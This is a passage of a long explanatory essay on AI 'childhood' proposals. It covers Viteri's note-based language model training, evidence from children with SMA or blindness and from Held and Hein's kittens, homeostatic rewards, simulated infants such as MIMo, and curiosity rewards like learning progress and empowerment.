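Viteri has since built a working version of part of his loop. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to read a question, write a short note of reasoning, and then predict the answer from the note alone. The question and the answer are observations, and the note is the state. The model is rewarded for notes that help it predict the correct answer. The reward is the log probability that the model gives to that answer after reading the note, minus the same figure for a note from a frozen copy of the original model.

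The same network writes the notes and makes the predictions, so the gradient has both of the terms derived above, with the signs reversed because a reward replaces the loss. The paper derives both terms explicitly and gives them equal weight. Across five sets of questions, the average score rose from 19.2% to 66.6%. With only the choice term, the average was still 62.0%, and on one set of school mathematics problems the score was higher without the prediction term, at 62.2% against 57.1%. For a model that had already read a great deal, most of the improvement evidently came from the choice term, which teaches the model which notes to write and which the 2023 loop left out.

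The model cannot avoid surprise by seeking out predictable observations, as an agent in a dark room would, because its notes do not affect what it observes next. The observations come from a fixed set of questions or from Wikipedia articles, so the model can lower its surprise only by using its notes to prepare better. This is a sensible design for the work's purpose of getting a model to explain its reasoning, but a system whose actions never affect what happens next is still learning from training data and not from an environment.

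A later plan would give the model some control over what it reads. In *attention guided rl for human like lms*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Viteri compares current training to raising a baby on random YouTube videos whose order it cannot influence. He proposes taking pairs of neighbouring sentences from a Wikipedia article and letting the model choose the order in which it sees them. The model would write a query, and a program would use the model's own attention mechanism to compare the query with the first sentence of each pair, then return the second sentence of the best-matching pair. Reinforcement learning would then favour queries that lead to low average surprise.

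Here the model's action does change its next observation, so both terms of the gradient would apply to a choice with consequences. The model's behavior would depend a good deal on whether it had to read every pair. If it did, it could lower its surprise only by finding an order in which earlier sentences help to explain later ones, as they do in a good lesson. If it could skip some pairs, it might do better by choosing the most formulaic sentences in the article. Viteri expected unstable training over long sequences to be the most likely cause of failure, and thought the best order might not be much better than the ordinary one.

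## What a body contributes

In 2023, Byrnes objected to Viteri that language models have no bodies and take no actions. Viteri replied that "bodies seem irrelevant". Byrnes partly conceded the point, saying they could imagine a quadriplegic child instead, since quadriplegic children can grow up into "perfectly lovely" adults. Viteri also said that GPT-4 had many human concepts without ever controlling a "meat suit", and asked what difference it would make to people if they turned out to be living in a simulation. His later plan would let a model choose the order of its reading, without giving it a body.

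Byrnes's concession is smaller than it looks, because a body gives a child at least four things:

- **Senses** are the channels through which observations arrive.
- **Control** means that the child's actions change what she senses next. If she turns her head, she sees something else.
- **Needs** are internal states, such as hunger or cold, that get worse if nobody does anything and that the child finds unpleasant.
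- **Presence** means that other people can notice her and respond, even when she isn't trying to do anything. A sleeping baby makes her parents whisper.

Quadriplegia takes away much of a child's control over her body, but she keeps nearly everything else a body contributes. She gets hungry, she can look at things and usually make sounds, and her parents respond. Byrnes's household camera, by contrast, had senses but no control or needs, and it was present only as much as the mother chose.

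### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In type 1, the most severe common form, untreated children never learn to sit without support. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (2021), Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues reviewed the records of 22 such children in Italy, aged 3 to 11, some of whom could not speak at all.

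Ordinary intelligence tests require a child to point or talk, so in this study an examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with whatever she could move, such as her eyes or an eyebrow. On a test of completing visual patterns, the median IQ was 120 and nobody scored below 100. Thirteen children also finished a grammar test that involved matching sentences to pictures, and their median score was at the 50th percentile for their age. The children's strength correlated strongly with how clearly they spoke (0.83) but not with their IQ (0.02).

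These children may not be typical. Of the 74 patients who came to the clinic, only 35 met the study's conditions, which included being medically stable and having a reliable signal for yes and no. The study had no control group, and its IQ test covered only one kind of reasoning. The first symptoms appeared at 4.4 months on average, so many of the children may have moved fairly normally as young babies. Still, these scores would be hard to explain if thinking and grammar depended on years of crawling and handling objects.

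The children also had more control than their diagnosis suggests. They could move their eyes, which may matter a good deal. Hein, whose work with kittens comes up below, hypothesised in a progress report that eye movements provide an innate link between seeing and acting. Fifteen of the 22 children drove powered wheelchairs, some with a tiny joystick. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* describes a study in which five one-year-olds came to drive such wheelchairs independently.

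Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) can usually sit and use their hands but can't crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with groups of 12 to 14 such children, aged between 20 and 37 months. None had ever driven a wheelchair. In one experiment, an adult hid an object under a cup on a tray and turned the tray halfway round, and the children found the object as often as healthy children of the same age. In another, they were better than healthy children at following an object moved out of sight. In the third, they were better at using words for places, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

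One explanation is that a child who can't fetch a toy has to get somebody else to fetch it, and saying "behind the chair" works better than saying "there". Another is that these children pay closer attention. In the hidden-object task, they took longer than the others to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, which suggests that they were thinking and not just moving slowly.

In healthy babies, moving around does seem to help. Babies who can crawl are better at finding hidden toys than babies of the same age who can't, though early crawlers may differ in other ways. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, describe an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning 30 six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl either to practise in a wheeled walker or to a control group. The babies who practised became better at telling an object from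 its mirror image. So locomotion is one good way to learn about space, though the children with SMA evidently learned about it in another way.

Less is certain about social development. Brusa, Buchignani and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive language and social communication abilities in children with spinal muscular atrophy*, studied children with type 1 who had received the new drugs for the disease. Of 15 children whose parents filled in a vocabulary checklist, 13 had learned to speak, but with fewer words than usual. Four of 37 reached the cut-off on a questionnaire that screens for autism. One of the four has since been diagnosed with autism, and another did not meet the criteria. Three of the four were among the children who could say the fewest words. The study was small and had no control group, so this is only weak evidence that a child whom others find hard to understand may also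 have trouble learning to get along with them.

Cerebral palsy also impairs movement, but it results from damage to the developing brain, and its effects on language vary much more. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* mentions one group of patients aged 2 to 18 in which 35.7% understood no communication. A quadriplegic child's language may therefore develop well or badly depending on whether her brain is intact, which fits Byrnes's view that the learner matters as well as the surroundings.

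### Children born blind

Viteri also pointed out that blindness doesn't prevent people from being intelligent. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) tested how much blindness delays early speech in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*. They collected vocabulary checklists for 40 children born blind, aged 7 to 57 months and with no other diagnosis, and compared them with those of 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about seven months behind on average, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind, and 19% were ahead of the typical sighted child.

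Blind children's vocabularies had much the same content as those of sighted children, with similar proportions of nouns and of concrete words. Some blind preschoolers even use words like "red". Blind adults do about as well as sighted adults on many language tasks and are faster on some. Losing a major sense thus seems to make learning language harder at first without much changing the child's eventual ability, though the delays grew longer with age over the period studied.

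The delay may come partly from parents having fewer chances to name things while their child is interested in them. Parents often name whatever their baby is looking at, but a blind baby's eyes don't show them what interests her. She also starts reaching for objects much later, at around 8 to 12 months, when she begins to reach for things that make a noise.

Posture has a similar effect in sighted babies. Chen and Monroy report that babies hear more words from adults when they spend more time sitting or being held, and fewer when they spend more time lying down. Parents also name more objects for a baby who is sitting up. So a body changes a child's training data partly by changing what other people do. Recordings from a head camera already include these effects for the one child who wore it.

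### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effect of controlling one's own movement from the effect of seeing. They reared kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around, and a mechanism moved the other in the same way, so that both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, but those that had been carried gave no sign that they could.

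*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten walked with one eye open and rode with the other open. Each kitten later passed the tests when using the eye it had walked with and failed them when using the other, which ruled out the explanation that riding had made the passengers generally timid.

Other researchers struggled to replicate the original result. Walk and colleagues suspected that the passengers had been bored, so they gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to recognise the drop, while kittens that had as much light but nothing interesting to do didn't. Walking can't be strictly necessary, because the kittens watching the cars had no control over their own movement from place to place. They could still move their heads and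 choose where to look, however. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* suggests instead that the original passengers may have seen the drop perfectly well but never learned what to do about it.

If the passenger kittens lacked attention, a next-token predictor may not share their problem, because its loss makes it process every token, whether or not the text is interesting. If they lacked the connection between seeing and acting, the predictor lacks it too. The mistakes predictors make when they start choosing actions, as in the game with the prize and the frog, suggest that this second problem is real for machines, whichever explanation is right for the kittens.

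| Case | Senses | Control | Needs | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with SMA type 1 | Intact | Eyes, some sounds, often a wheelchair | Intact | Reduced, because few people understand her signals |
| Child with SMA type 2 | Intact | Hands and voice, but no crawling or walking | Intact | Largely intact |
| Child born blind | No sight | Largely intact, but delayed reaching | Intact | Reduced, because her gaze reveals little |
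| Passenger kitten | Intact | None over where it went | Intact | Not tested |
| Household camera | Sight and hearing | None | None | Only what the mother gives it |

The children's results support Viteri's view about legs, hands and eyes, but they can't test his view about needs, because every child in these studies had needs.

### How a need becomes a reward

Byrnes considered needs the important part. An animal eats when it is hungry, he argued, because it finds eating rewarding, and it will do so even if it has never seen another animal eat. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their ideal levels. Let hᵢ be the current level of one such quantity and hᵢ* its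 ideal level, or set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from where it should be:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the levels together, and n and m are numbers that determine the shape of the curve. The reward for whatever happens next is the fall in drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

For a single quantity with n = m = 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose a learner's energy has a set point of 10, falls by 1 at every step, and rises by 3 when somebody feeds the learner. Suppose also that saying "I'm hungry" brings food 80% of the time and staying silent never does.

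At an energy of 4, the drive is 6. If food comes, energy rises to 6 and the drive falls to 4, for a reward of 2. Without food, energy falls to 3 and the reward is −1. At an energy of 10, the learner is full, and food would raise its energy to 12, for a reward of −2.

| Energy | Average reward for silence | Average reward for "I'm hungry" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.8 |

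Reinforcement learning will therefore make the learner more likely to say the sentence when it is hungry and less likely to when it is full. Unlike a model trained on a recorded hunger signal, this learner speaks because speaking gets it fed. If its parents stopped responding, saying the sentence would bring no more reward than staying silent.

The learner's honesty depends on the exact formula. If the drive counted only shortages, so that overeating did no harm, asking for food at an energy of 10 would bring an average reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, which is better than the −1 for staying silent. The learner would claim to be hungry all the time.

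The choice of n and m also affects how rewarding a meal is. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for one quantity is the square of the distance. Raising energy from 4 to 7 then gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27, while raising it from 7 to 10 gives only 9. The same meal is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier learner, as it is to a hungrier animal.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, as long as it values earlier rewards more than later ones. Without that preference, the rewards along any path add up to

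[D(H₀) − D(H₁)] + [D(H₁) − D(H₂)] + … + [D(Hₜ₋₁) − D(Hₜ)] = D(H₀) − D(Hₜ)

The score depends only on the learner's state at the start and the end, so a learner that starved all week and ate on Sunday would score as well as one that ate every day.

This reward can also produce planning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold and learns to start shivering at the bell. It also notes that simulated bodies have learned to move around simply because food was somewhere else, and that the method has worked on a real robot. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) studies an agent whose internal state drifts whenever it does nothing, so it can't succeed by sitting still, unlike the agent in the dark room.

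Machines could have needs of their own. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving AI systems internal variables such as energy, heat and motor strain, each with a preferred range, and penalising the system when a variable leaves its range. Training would then favour behaviour that gets a low battery charged, so a low battery would matter to the system in at least that sense.

An engineer still has to choose the variables and their set points. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the drive can be read as surprise, with the set point as the state the body expects to be in. The set point is then one of the fixed expectations that someone also had to supply for active inference. The formula is short, which suits Viteri's hope for light shaping. But it provides hunger and not affection, so a learner with no other reward would value its mother only as a source of food.

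Hunger may not be the need that matters most for learning to talk. Twenty of the 22 children in Zappa and colleagues' study were fed through a tube into the stomach. They understood language normally, although asking for food would have gained them little if their meals came on a schedule. They had other reasons to communicate, such as discomfort and boredom. A machine might also do without hunger if it had some other need that people could meet.

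### Simulated infants

Researchers have already built virtual bodies for experiments of this kind. The most detailed is probably MIMo, a simulated infant with sight, touch, balance and a sense of where its limbs are. *MIMo grows!* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that can match the size and strength of a child of any age from birth to 24 months. Its vision is blurrier at younger ages. Researchers can also delay its signals to imitate the delays in nerves. When they trained it to reach for a target, it learned more slowly with longer delays and moved shakily. Its rooms and toys can be varied at random. The simulation is cheaper and easier to use than robots, and easier for other laboratories to reproduce.

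MIMo provides senses and control, which the children in the studies above could partly do without. It can't yet hear or feel pain, and this version has nobody to interact with. Its bodily signals also don't reward it unless a researcher writes a reward, which in the reaching experiment was for touching the target.

*Baby Sophia* (2025) trained a virtual infant in a simulator called BabyBench, using rewards that came from the infant's own exploration. The infant learned to touch different parts of its body and to watch its hands, as real babies do. The paper concludes that curiosity alone can drive this kind of learning. But in addition to curiosity, the researchers gave the infant a map that grouped touch signals by body part, a reward with several components, and a two-stage training schedule.

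Other projects add realism by replaying recorded movements. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) copied real babies' movements onto MIMo and onto iCub, a child-sized robot, to reconstruct what the babies would have felt and seen. MIMo's joints matched the babies' to within 2 degrees on average. This produces excellent data for studying babies, but MIMo, like the passenger kitten, controls none of its own movements. The original *MIMo* (2023) paper made the same criticism of models that learn from babies' recordings, because the infant actively generated the experience that the model only observes.

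*Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) gives MIMo a simulated adult caregiver. An actor handled a newborn-sized doll, and the caregiver repeats the actor's movements on MIMo, whose skin has about 3,000 touch sensors. The simulation records where the caregiver touches the infant and what the infant sees. So far, the caregiver can't respond as a parent would if MIMo squirmed or cried, because its movements are fixed in advance.

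### Could text be enough?

A text-only world could provide some version of all four things. Messages would serve as sensory input, and the model's replies would change the next message. A program could track an energy level and turn it into reward. People could address the model by name and ask why it had gone quiet.

Some children with type 1 SMA had little means of communicating beyond moving an eyebrow to signal yes or no. Each signal conveys at most one bit, far less than a typed sentence. So a childhood can work even when the child can express very little at a time.

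The same children could still see faces, hear voices and feel people pick them up, however. A blind child has touch and sound, and Helen Keller, whom Turing cited, had touch. No human case shows that a childhood can work when all input is text. GPT-4 shows that a model can acquire many human concepts from text, but that text was written by people who had bodies and wrote about them. Its concepts are also little evidence about whether it had anything like a child's motives, which the needs are meant to supply.

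Such a world would also need people. Real people would give the model real company, but they could interact with it only at human speed. Simulated people could run much faster, but the obvious way to build them is with language models, as in the experiment where Gemini played the parent. The model would then grow up among imitations of people, and any mistakes in the imitations would become part of its upbringing.

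Computation is a smaller obstacle than the time a human caregiver would need. MIMo's simulation advances in steps of 5 milliseconds, so the first two years of life would take about 12.6 billion steps, and eighteen years about 114 billion. López and colleagues say it runs faster than real time. At fifty times real speed, an eighteen-year childhood would take a little over four months, but a human mother can't talk fifty times faster, so with her it would take the full eighteen years. Viteri conceded that his proposal would be less plausible if it needed long stretches in a physics simulator, and he was already worried about time. A machine that began a real-time childhood during his exchange with Byrnes would have been about three years old at the end of 2026.

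Engineers could place a hundred copies of a learner with a different family each and combine what the copies learned, gathering a century of experience in a year. That might work well for vocabulary or grasping a spoon, but it would work less well for anything that depends on a long history with the same person, because no copy would have known anybody for more than a year.

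## Curiosity and play as motives

Needs such as hunger give a learner reasons to deal with people, but a child who is fed, warm and rested still plays. Byrnes treated play as a clear example of something that childhood depends on but a household can't supply.

### Byrnes's argument

Viteri had imagined an AI that "has to learn to play well with peers", and Byrnes objected to the words "has to". Some children are autistic, introverted or awkward, and outside a few cultures no adult forces children to play together. His argument has four steps:

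1. Children play with one another because they want to.
2. The wish comes from a play drive in the child's brain, which many other animals share, and not from the setting.
3. An AI placed among children therefore either has such a drive or doesn't have a human-like childhood.
4. If programmers gave it the drive, its upbringing is no longer doing all the work.

Byrnes's own examples show that the third step is too strong as stated. A boy who prefers beetles to other boys still has a human childhood. A safer claim is that a human-like childhood needs some of the motives that keep children busy when they need nothing, in roughly the mixtures found among children. This leaves open whether an AI needs a specific drive for play. A more general motive, such as curiosity, might be enough to lead it to toys and playmates. Researchers can write a curiosity reward in one line, so if curiosity were enough,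 Viteri's hope for light shaping would be much more plausible.

### Useful for what?

Viteri answered that play evolved because it is useful, and would be useful to a language model too. If several models share an environment, each knows things that would help the others predict it, so they would all gain from playing together. Byrnes asked whether they were now evolving the AIs. He said that a model trained by next-token prediction produces an output because it is likely, not because it is useful. Viteri replied that selection also acts on models, citing GPT-4, which became common because people find it useful.

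Play fighting uses a young animal's energy and sometimes injures it, but may make it a more capable adult. Because evolution works on whole lifetimes, genes that made play enjoyable could spread even though no animal knew about the benefit. Similarly, a girl playing tag isn't trying to improve her future reflexes.

Next-token training, by contrast, does not reward an action for its later benefits. Suppose a message from another model would cut the loss on the next document from 5 bits per word to 4, saving 1,000 bits over 1,000 words. If the message is already in the context, training will teach the model to use it. But if the model has to request the message first, the prediction loss does not make the request more likely, for the same reason that it did not push the model towards C in the two-letter game. Viteri is right that the other models have useful information, but nothing in his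 loop makes a model more likely to seek information because it will be useful later.

Engineers could copy evolution more closely by running many learners and keeping the best predictors. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can favour learners that make their own future easier to predict, so it might produce something like a wish to talk to well-informed neighbours. Customers who chose GPT-4 were also doing a kind of selection, but they chose it for its good answers, and few cared whether it liked to play.

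### Telling curiosity and play apart

Exploration is the behaviour of trying or looking at something unfamiliar, for whatever reason, so a robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random explores a room. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes five exploration strategies for training language models to reason, and rewarding novelty or curiosity is only one of them.

Curiosity is the tendency to find learning rewarding. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes knowledge-based curiosity, which motivates a learner to improve its model of the world, from competence-based curiosity, which leads it to set itself new goals and practise until it can reach them. For example, a toddler may want to find out what is in a box or learn to open it by herself.

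Play is harder to define. In 2005, the ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed that behaviour counts as play if it meets five conditions. The behaviour must not fully serve its usual purpose in that situation, and the animal must do it for its own sake. It must differ from the serious version, for instance by being exaggerated or unfinished, and it must recur, but not in a rigid form. The animal must also be relaxed, with no pressing hunger or danger. These conditions count a well-fed kitten stalking a sock as playing, but not a hungry cat stalking a mouse.

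In play with objects, a child handles things in varied ways. The psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished this from exploration in the 1960s by watching children with a new toy. They first investigated what the toy could do, then relaxed and tried out what they could do with it. In pretend play, a child treats one thing as another while knowing that it isn't, as when she uses a banana as a phone. Play with companions needs a partner who joins in. Two sisters who chase each other around a familiar table aren't exploring, and they probably aren't learning much about the table.

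### Evidence for a play drive

Rats are the easiest animals in which to test whether the wish to play comes from the brain. Young rats often wrestle, pouncing on each other's necks and pinning each other down. In the early 1990s, research groups led by Sergio Pellis and Jaak Panksepp removed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from newborn rats. These rats later started play fights about as often as intact ones. They were pinned less often, partly because they defended themselves differently.

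The cortex does much of a mammal's learning about the world, so the urge to wrestle must come largely from older structures underneath it. This fits Viteri's suggestion in his post that a pretrained model with reinforcement learning added may be a fair analogy for how the brain's learning and steering systems combine. That origin is also mildly encouraging for him, because a drive that doesn't need the cortex might be fairly compact, though nobody has yet written it down as a reward function.

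Play also behaves like a need in rats. Panksepp and William Beatty found in 1980 that young rats play more after spending some hours alone.

Keeping rats from playing has lasting effects. In the 1970s, Dorothy Einon and colleagues raised rats alone at different ages and found that isolation between about 25 and 45 days, when rats play most, made them slower to get used to new things as adults. Isolation removes much more than play, so the researchers gave some isolated rats an hour a day with a partner. This largely prevented the damage if the partner was playful, but not if it was too drugged to play, which is good evidence that play itself mattered. No comparable experiment exists for children, and those who grow up without play have usually lacked much else.

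### Four ways to reward curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one of the first artificial versions of curiosity in the early 1990s. The learner has a model that predicts what it will observe, and its reward is the prediction error. With probabilities, the reward for observation oₜ₊₁ after action aₜ is

r = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ)

The curiosity reward is the ordinary prediction loss. Training still changes the model's weights to reduce this loss, but it rewards the policy that chooses actions for increasing it. The learner therefore seeks out whatever its model can't yet predict, and would leave a dark room once its model had learned to predict the darkness.

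*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the well-known flaw in this reward, the noisy-TV problem. Static on a television never becomes predictable, so a learner rewarded for prediction error could watch it forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

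Burda and colleagues proposed another reward in the same year, random network distillation. One neural network, f, has random weights that never change, so its output for a given picture is arbitrary but always the same. A second network, g, learns to reproduce f's output for everything the agent sees. The reward is the remaining gap between them:

r = ‖g(o) − f(o)‖²

The gap is small for pictures like those g has trained on and large for new ones. Because f always gives the same output for the same picture, g's task is always learnable, which removes one cause of the noisy-TV problem. Endless static may still attract the agent because every frame is new. Random moves almost never score in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but an agent given the gap as a bonus on top of the game's own score beat the average human without seeing anyone else play.

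A third approach rewards learning progress, the fall in prediction error. Schmidhuber introduced it in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives a version for single observations:

r = log p(o | model after learning) − log p(o | model before learning)

If learning from an event raises the probability that the model gives to it from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Pure noise earns nothing, because there is nothing in it to learn. In practice, researchers often compare average errors over two stretches of experience:

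learning progress = average error earlier − average error recently

The fourth reward, empowerment, measures control instead of knowledge. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005. The empowerment of a situation s is the largest amount of information that the learner's actions A can carry about what happens next, S′:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

If a toy has four buttons and each makes a different sound, a child can produce any of four outcomes at will, and the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The empowerment is 0 if all four buttons make the same sound, or if every button plays a random sound each time. An agent seeking empowerment would therefore quickly lose interest in a television showing static. It prefers situations in which it can control what happens, even if it has nothing left to learn there.

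### One choice, three rewards

Suppose a learner can spend its next hour on one of three activities. It has mastered the first, so the prediction error stays at 0.1. The second is pure noise, so the error stays at 1.0. The third is learnable, and the error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 with recent practice.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for low error | Reward for high error | Learning progress |
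|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.1 | 0.1 | **−0.1** | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | **1.0** | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | **0.3** |

The highest reward in each column is in bold. Rewarding low error leads a learner to repeat what it has mastered, while rewarding high error leads it to watch the noise. Only a reward for learning progress leads it to choose the learnable activity.

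Viteri suggested that a language model might tell its trainers what it wanted to read, though perhaps only once it was fairly competent. A model rewarded for low loss would choose legal boilerplate and nursery rhymes it already knew, while one rewarded for high loss would choose tables of random digits. A model rewarded for progress might choose a textbook slightly beyond its current ability, which is closer to what a parent would hope for.

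Rewarding learning progress also produces something like boredom. If the error in the third activity falls to 0.2 and then levels off, the reward for that activity drops to zero and the learner moves on. No parent has to put the lessons in order, because the reward depends on how fast the learner is currently improving at each activity.

Progress is hard to measure. Suppose the error on the noise varies from try to try with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the learner averages over 100 tries in each period, the error will typically rise or fall by about 0.07 between periods by chance, which is easy to distinguish from a real improvement of 0.3. With only 4 tries per period, the typical chance difference is about 0.35, and the noise may well look more promising than a subject the learner is really improving at. A child with one afternoon and dozens of possible activities has the same problem,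 because they can try each activity only a few times.

### What children find interesting

Babies also seem to avoid both extremes. In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed 7- and 8-month-olds animations in which objects appeared from behind boxes or other covers in sequences of varying predictability. The researchers used a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of each event from what the baby had seen so far. They measured the event's complexity as the negative log of that probability, the same quantity as in the first reward above. Babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

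Learning progress would explain why the babies looked away from both predictable and chaotic events, since they can learn little from the first and the second are hard to learn from. But the experiment measured how surprising the events were, not how much the babies learned from them. Babies with a built-in preference for moderate surprise would look away at the same moments.

A 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz is closer to play. They showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw an adult press both levers at once, so they couldn't tell which lever worked which toy. Others saw the adult press them separately. When the researchers then offered a new box as well, the children who had seen the levers pressed separately mostly preferred the new one, while the others spent more time on the old box. A simple liking for novelty would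 have drawn both groups to the new box, so the children who stayed with the old one apparently wanted to find out which lever worked which toy.

Curiosity explains less of what a child does after finding something out. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), 175 people played a game in which they chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover each recipe by trial and error. Nobody paid them for learning recipes or told them about the test at the end. Many worked out the recipes one by one and then cycled through them again, as if rehearsing. A learner rewarded only for progress gets no reward for repeating a recipe it already knows. Some versions of this reward count forgetting as well as improvement, which would bring a learner back to skills it is starting to lose. But small children also repeat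 things they are in no danger of forgetting, which Jean Piaget attributed to the pleasure of exercising a skill.

Pretend play is even further from curiosity. A girl who pretends a banana is a phone knows it's a banana, and her game won't improve her predictions about bananas. Many psychologists have thought that pretending must be important for development, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In 2013, Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed whether pretend play is essential to development, one of several routes to the same skills, or a by-product of something else that produces those skills, such as a talkative parent. They concluded that the existing studies didn't support strong claims that pretending is uniquely important. In many of the older experiments, the adults who tested the children knew which ones had received play training. When Peter Smith and Susan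 Whitney ran a creativity experiment in 1987 with testers who didn't know, the benefit of play disappeared.

An artificial childhood may therefore not need pretend play to produce a capable adult. But a human-like childhood would presumably include it, because nearly all children pretend, whether or not pretending benefits them.

### Curiosity rewards in language models

Researchers have recently added such rewards to language models, mostly to make them better at mathematics. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems. The usual reward in such training depends only on whether the final answer is right, and models tend to settle too early on a few ways of reasoning. The researchers added a bonus for answers that the model itself found surprising:

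B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here o₁ to o_T are the tokens of the model's own answer and π is its policy. The bonus was capped at a fraction of the ordinary reward to stop the model from earning it with gibberish. A surprising correct answer then earned more than an unsurprising correct one, and a confident mistake was penalized more than a hesitant one.

The average score on four sets of problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 questions of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain depended on withdrawing the bonus. When the researchers kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. Reducing it linearly gave 48.7, and starting with a strong bonus and then removing it abruptly gave the best result. A gain of 2.4 points in mathematics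 is weak support for the similar and common view of childhood as a time for trying things out before settling down.

Dai and colleagues compare their bonus to the curiosity of small children. Amayuelas and colleagues object that it measures surprise at the model's own output, not at how the world responds. This seems right. The bonus is like praising a toddler for saying something she doesn't usually say, whereas the toddler's own curiosity is about what happens when she tips over her cup. The bonus rewards variety, which is useful when a correct answer is hard to find.

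Another way to reward variety is to count how often the learner has been in each situation. The classic bonus is 1/√N, where N is that count, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Dai and colleagues tried this first, but their method of sorting answers put most of them into the same few groups, which made the counts nearly useless. *Count Counts* (2025) instead estimates the counts with an extra neural network, and reports better results on complex reasoning problems and more varied reasoning.

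*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tests learning progress more directly. The researchers trained a small language model to act in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it can pick things up, grow plants with water, use plants to raise herbivores, and use herbivores to raise carnivores. They gave it 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, so an agent that chose goals at random would fail most of the time. Another 16% only required picking something up, and 0.1% involved raising a carnivore.

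For each goal g, the system estimates the agent's current chance of success C(g), compares it with an earlier estimate, and practises goals more often the more the estimate has changed:

absolute learning progress = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Repeatedly testing the agent on every goal would take far too long, so a second copy of the language model learns to predict the agent's chance of success at each one. Because this copy represents similar goals in similar ways, success at growing one plant also raises its estimates for other plants.

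After 500,000 attempts, this was the only method to reach at least 90% success in every category without an expert first sorting the goals into groups. A simpler method learned even faster when given expert groups, partly because it could rule out all the impossible goals together. On goals the agent had never practised, the first method's predicted chance of success was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

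So an agent can use learning progress to organise its practice, from picking up a cup to raising a lion, without a teacher. But people had written the list of goals. Learning progress only determined which goal the agent tried next, and its reward still came from achieving that goal.

Rewarding an agent for learning progress does not always work best. The agent in *WorldLLM* (2025) writes theories about its surroundings in plain English and revises them as it acts. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, it did best when rewarded for prediction error, and a version rewarded for progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The learning-progress formula also has to score an observation again after the model has learned from it, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that the prediction errors of a model that learns only from its prompt can't provide this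 score in general.

### Are ordinary language models already curious?

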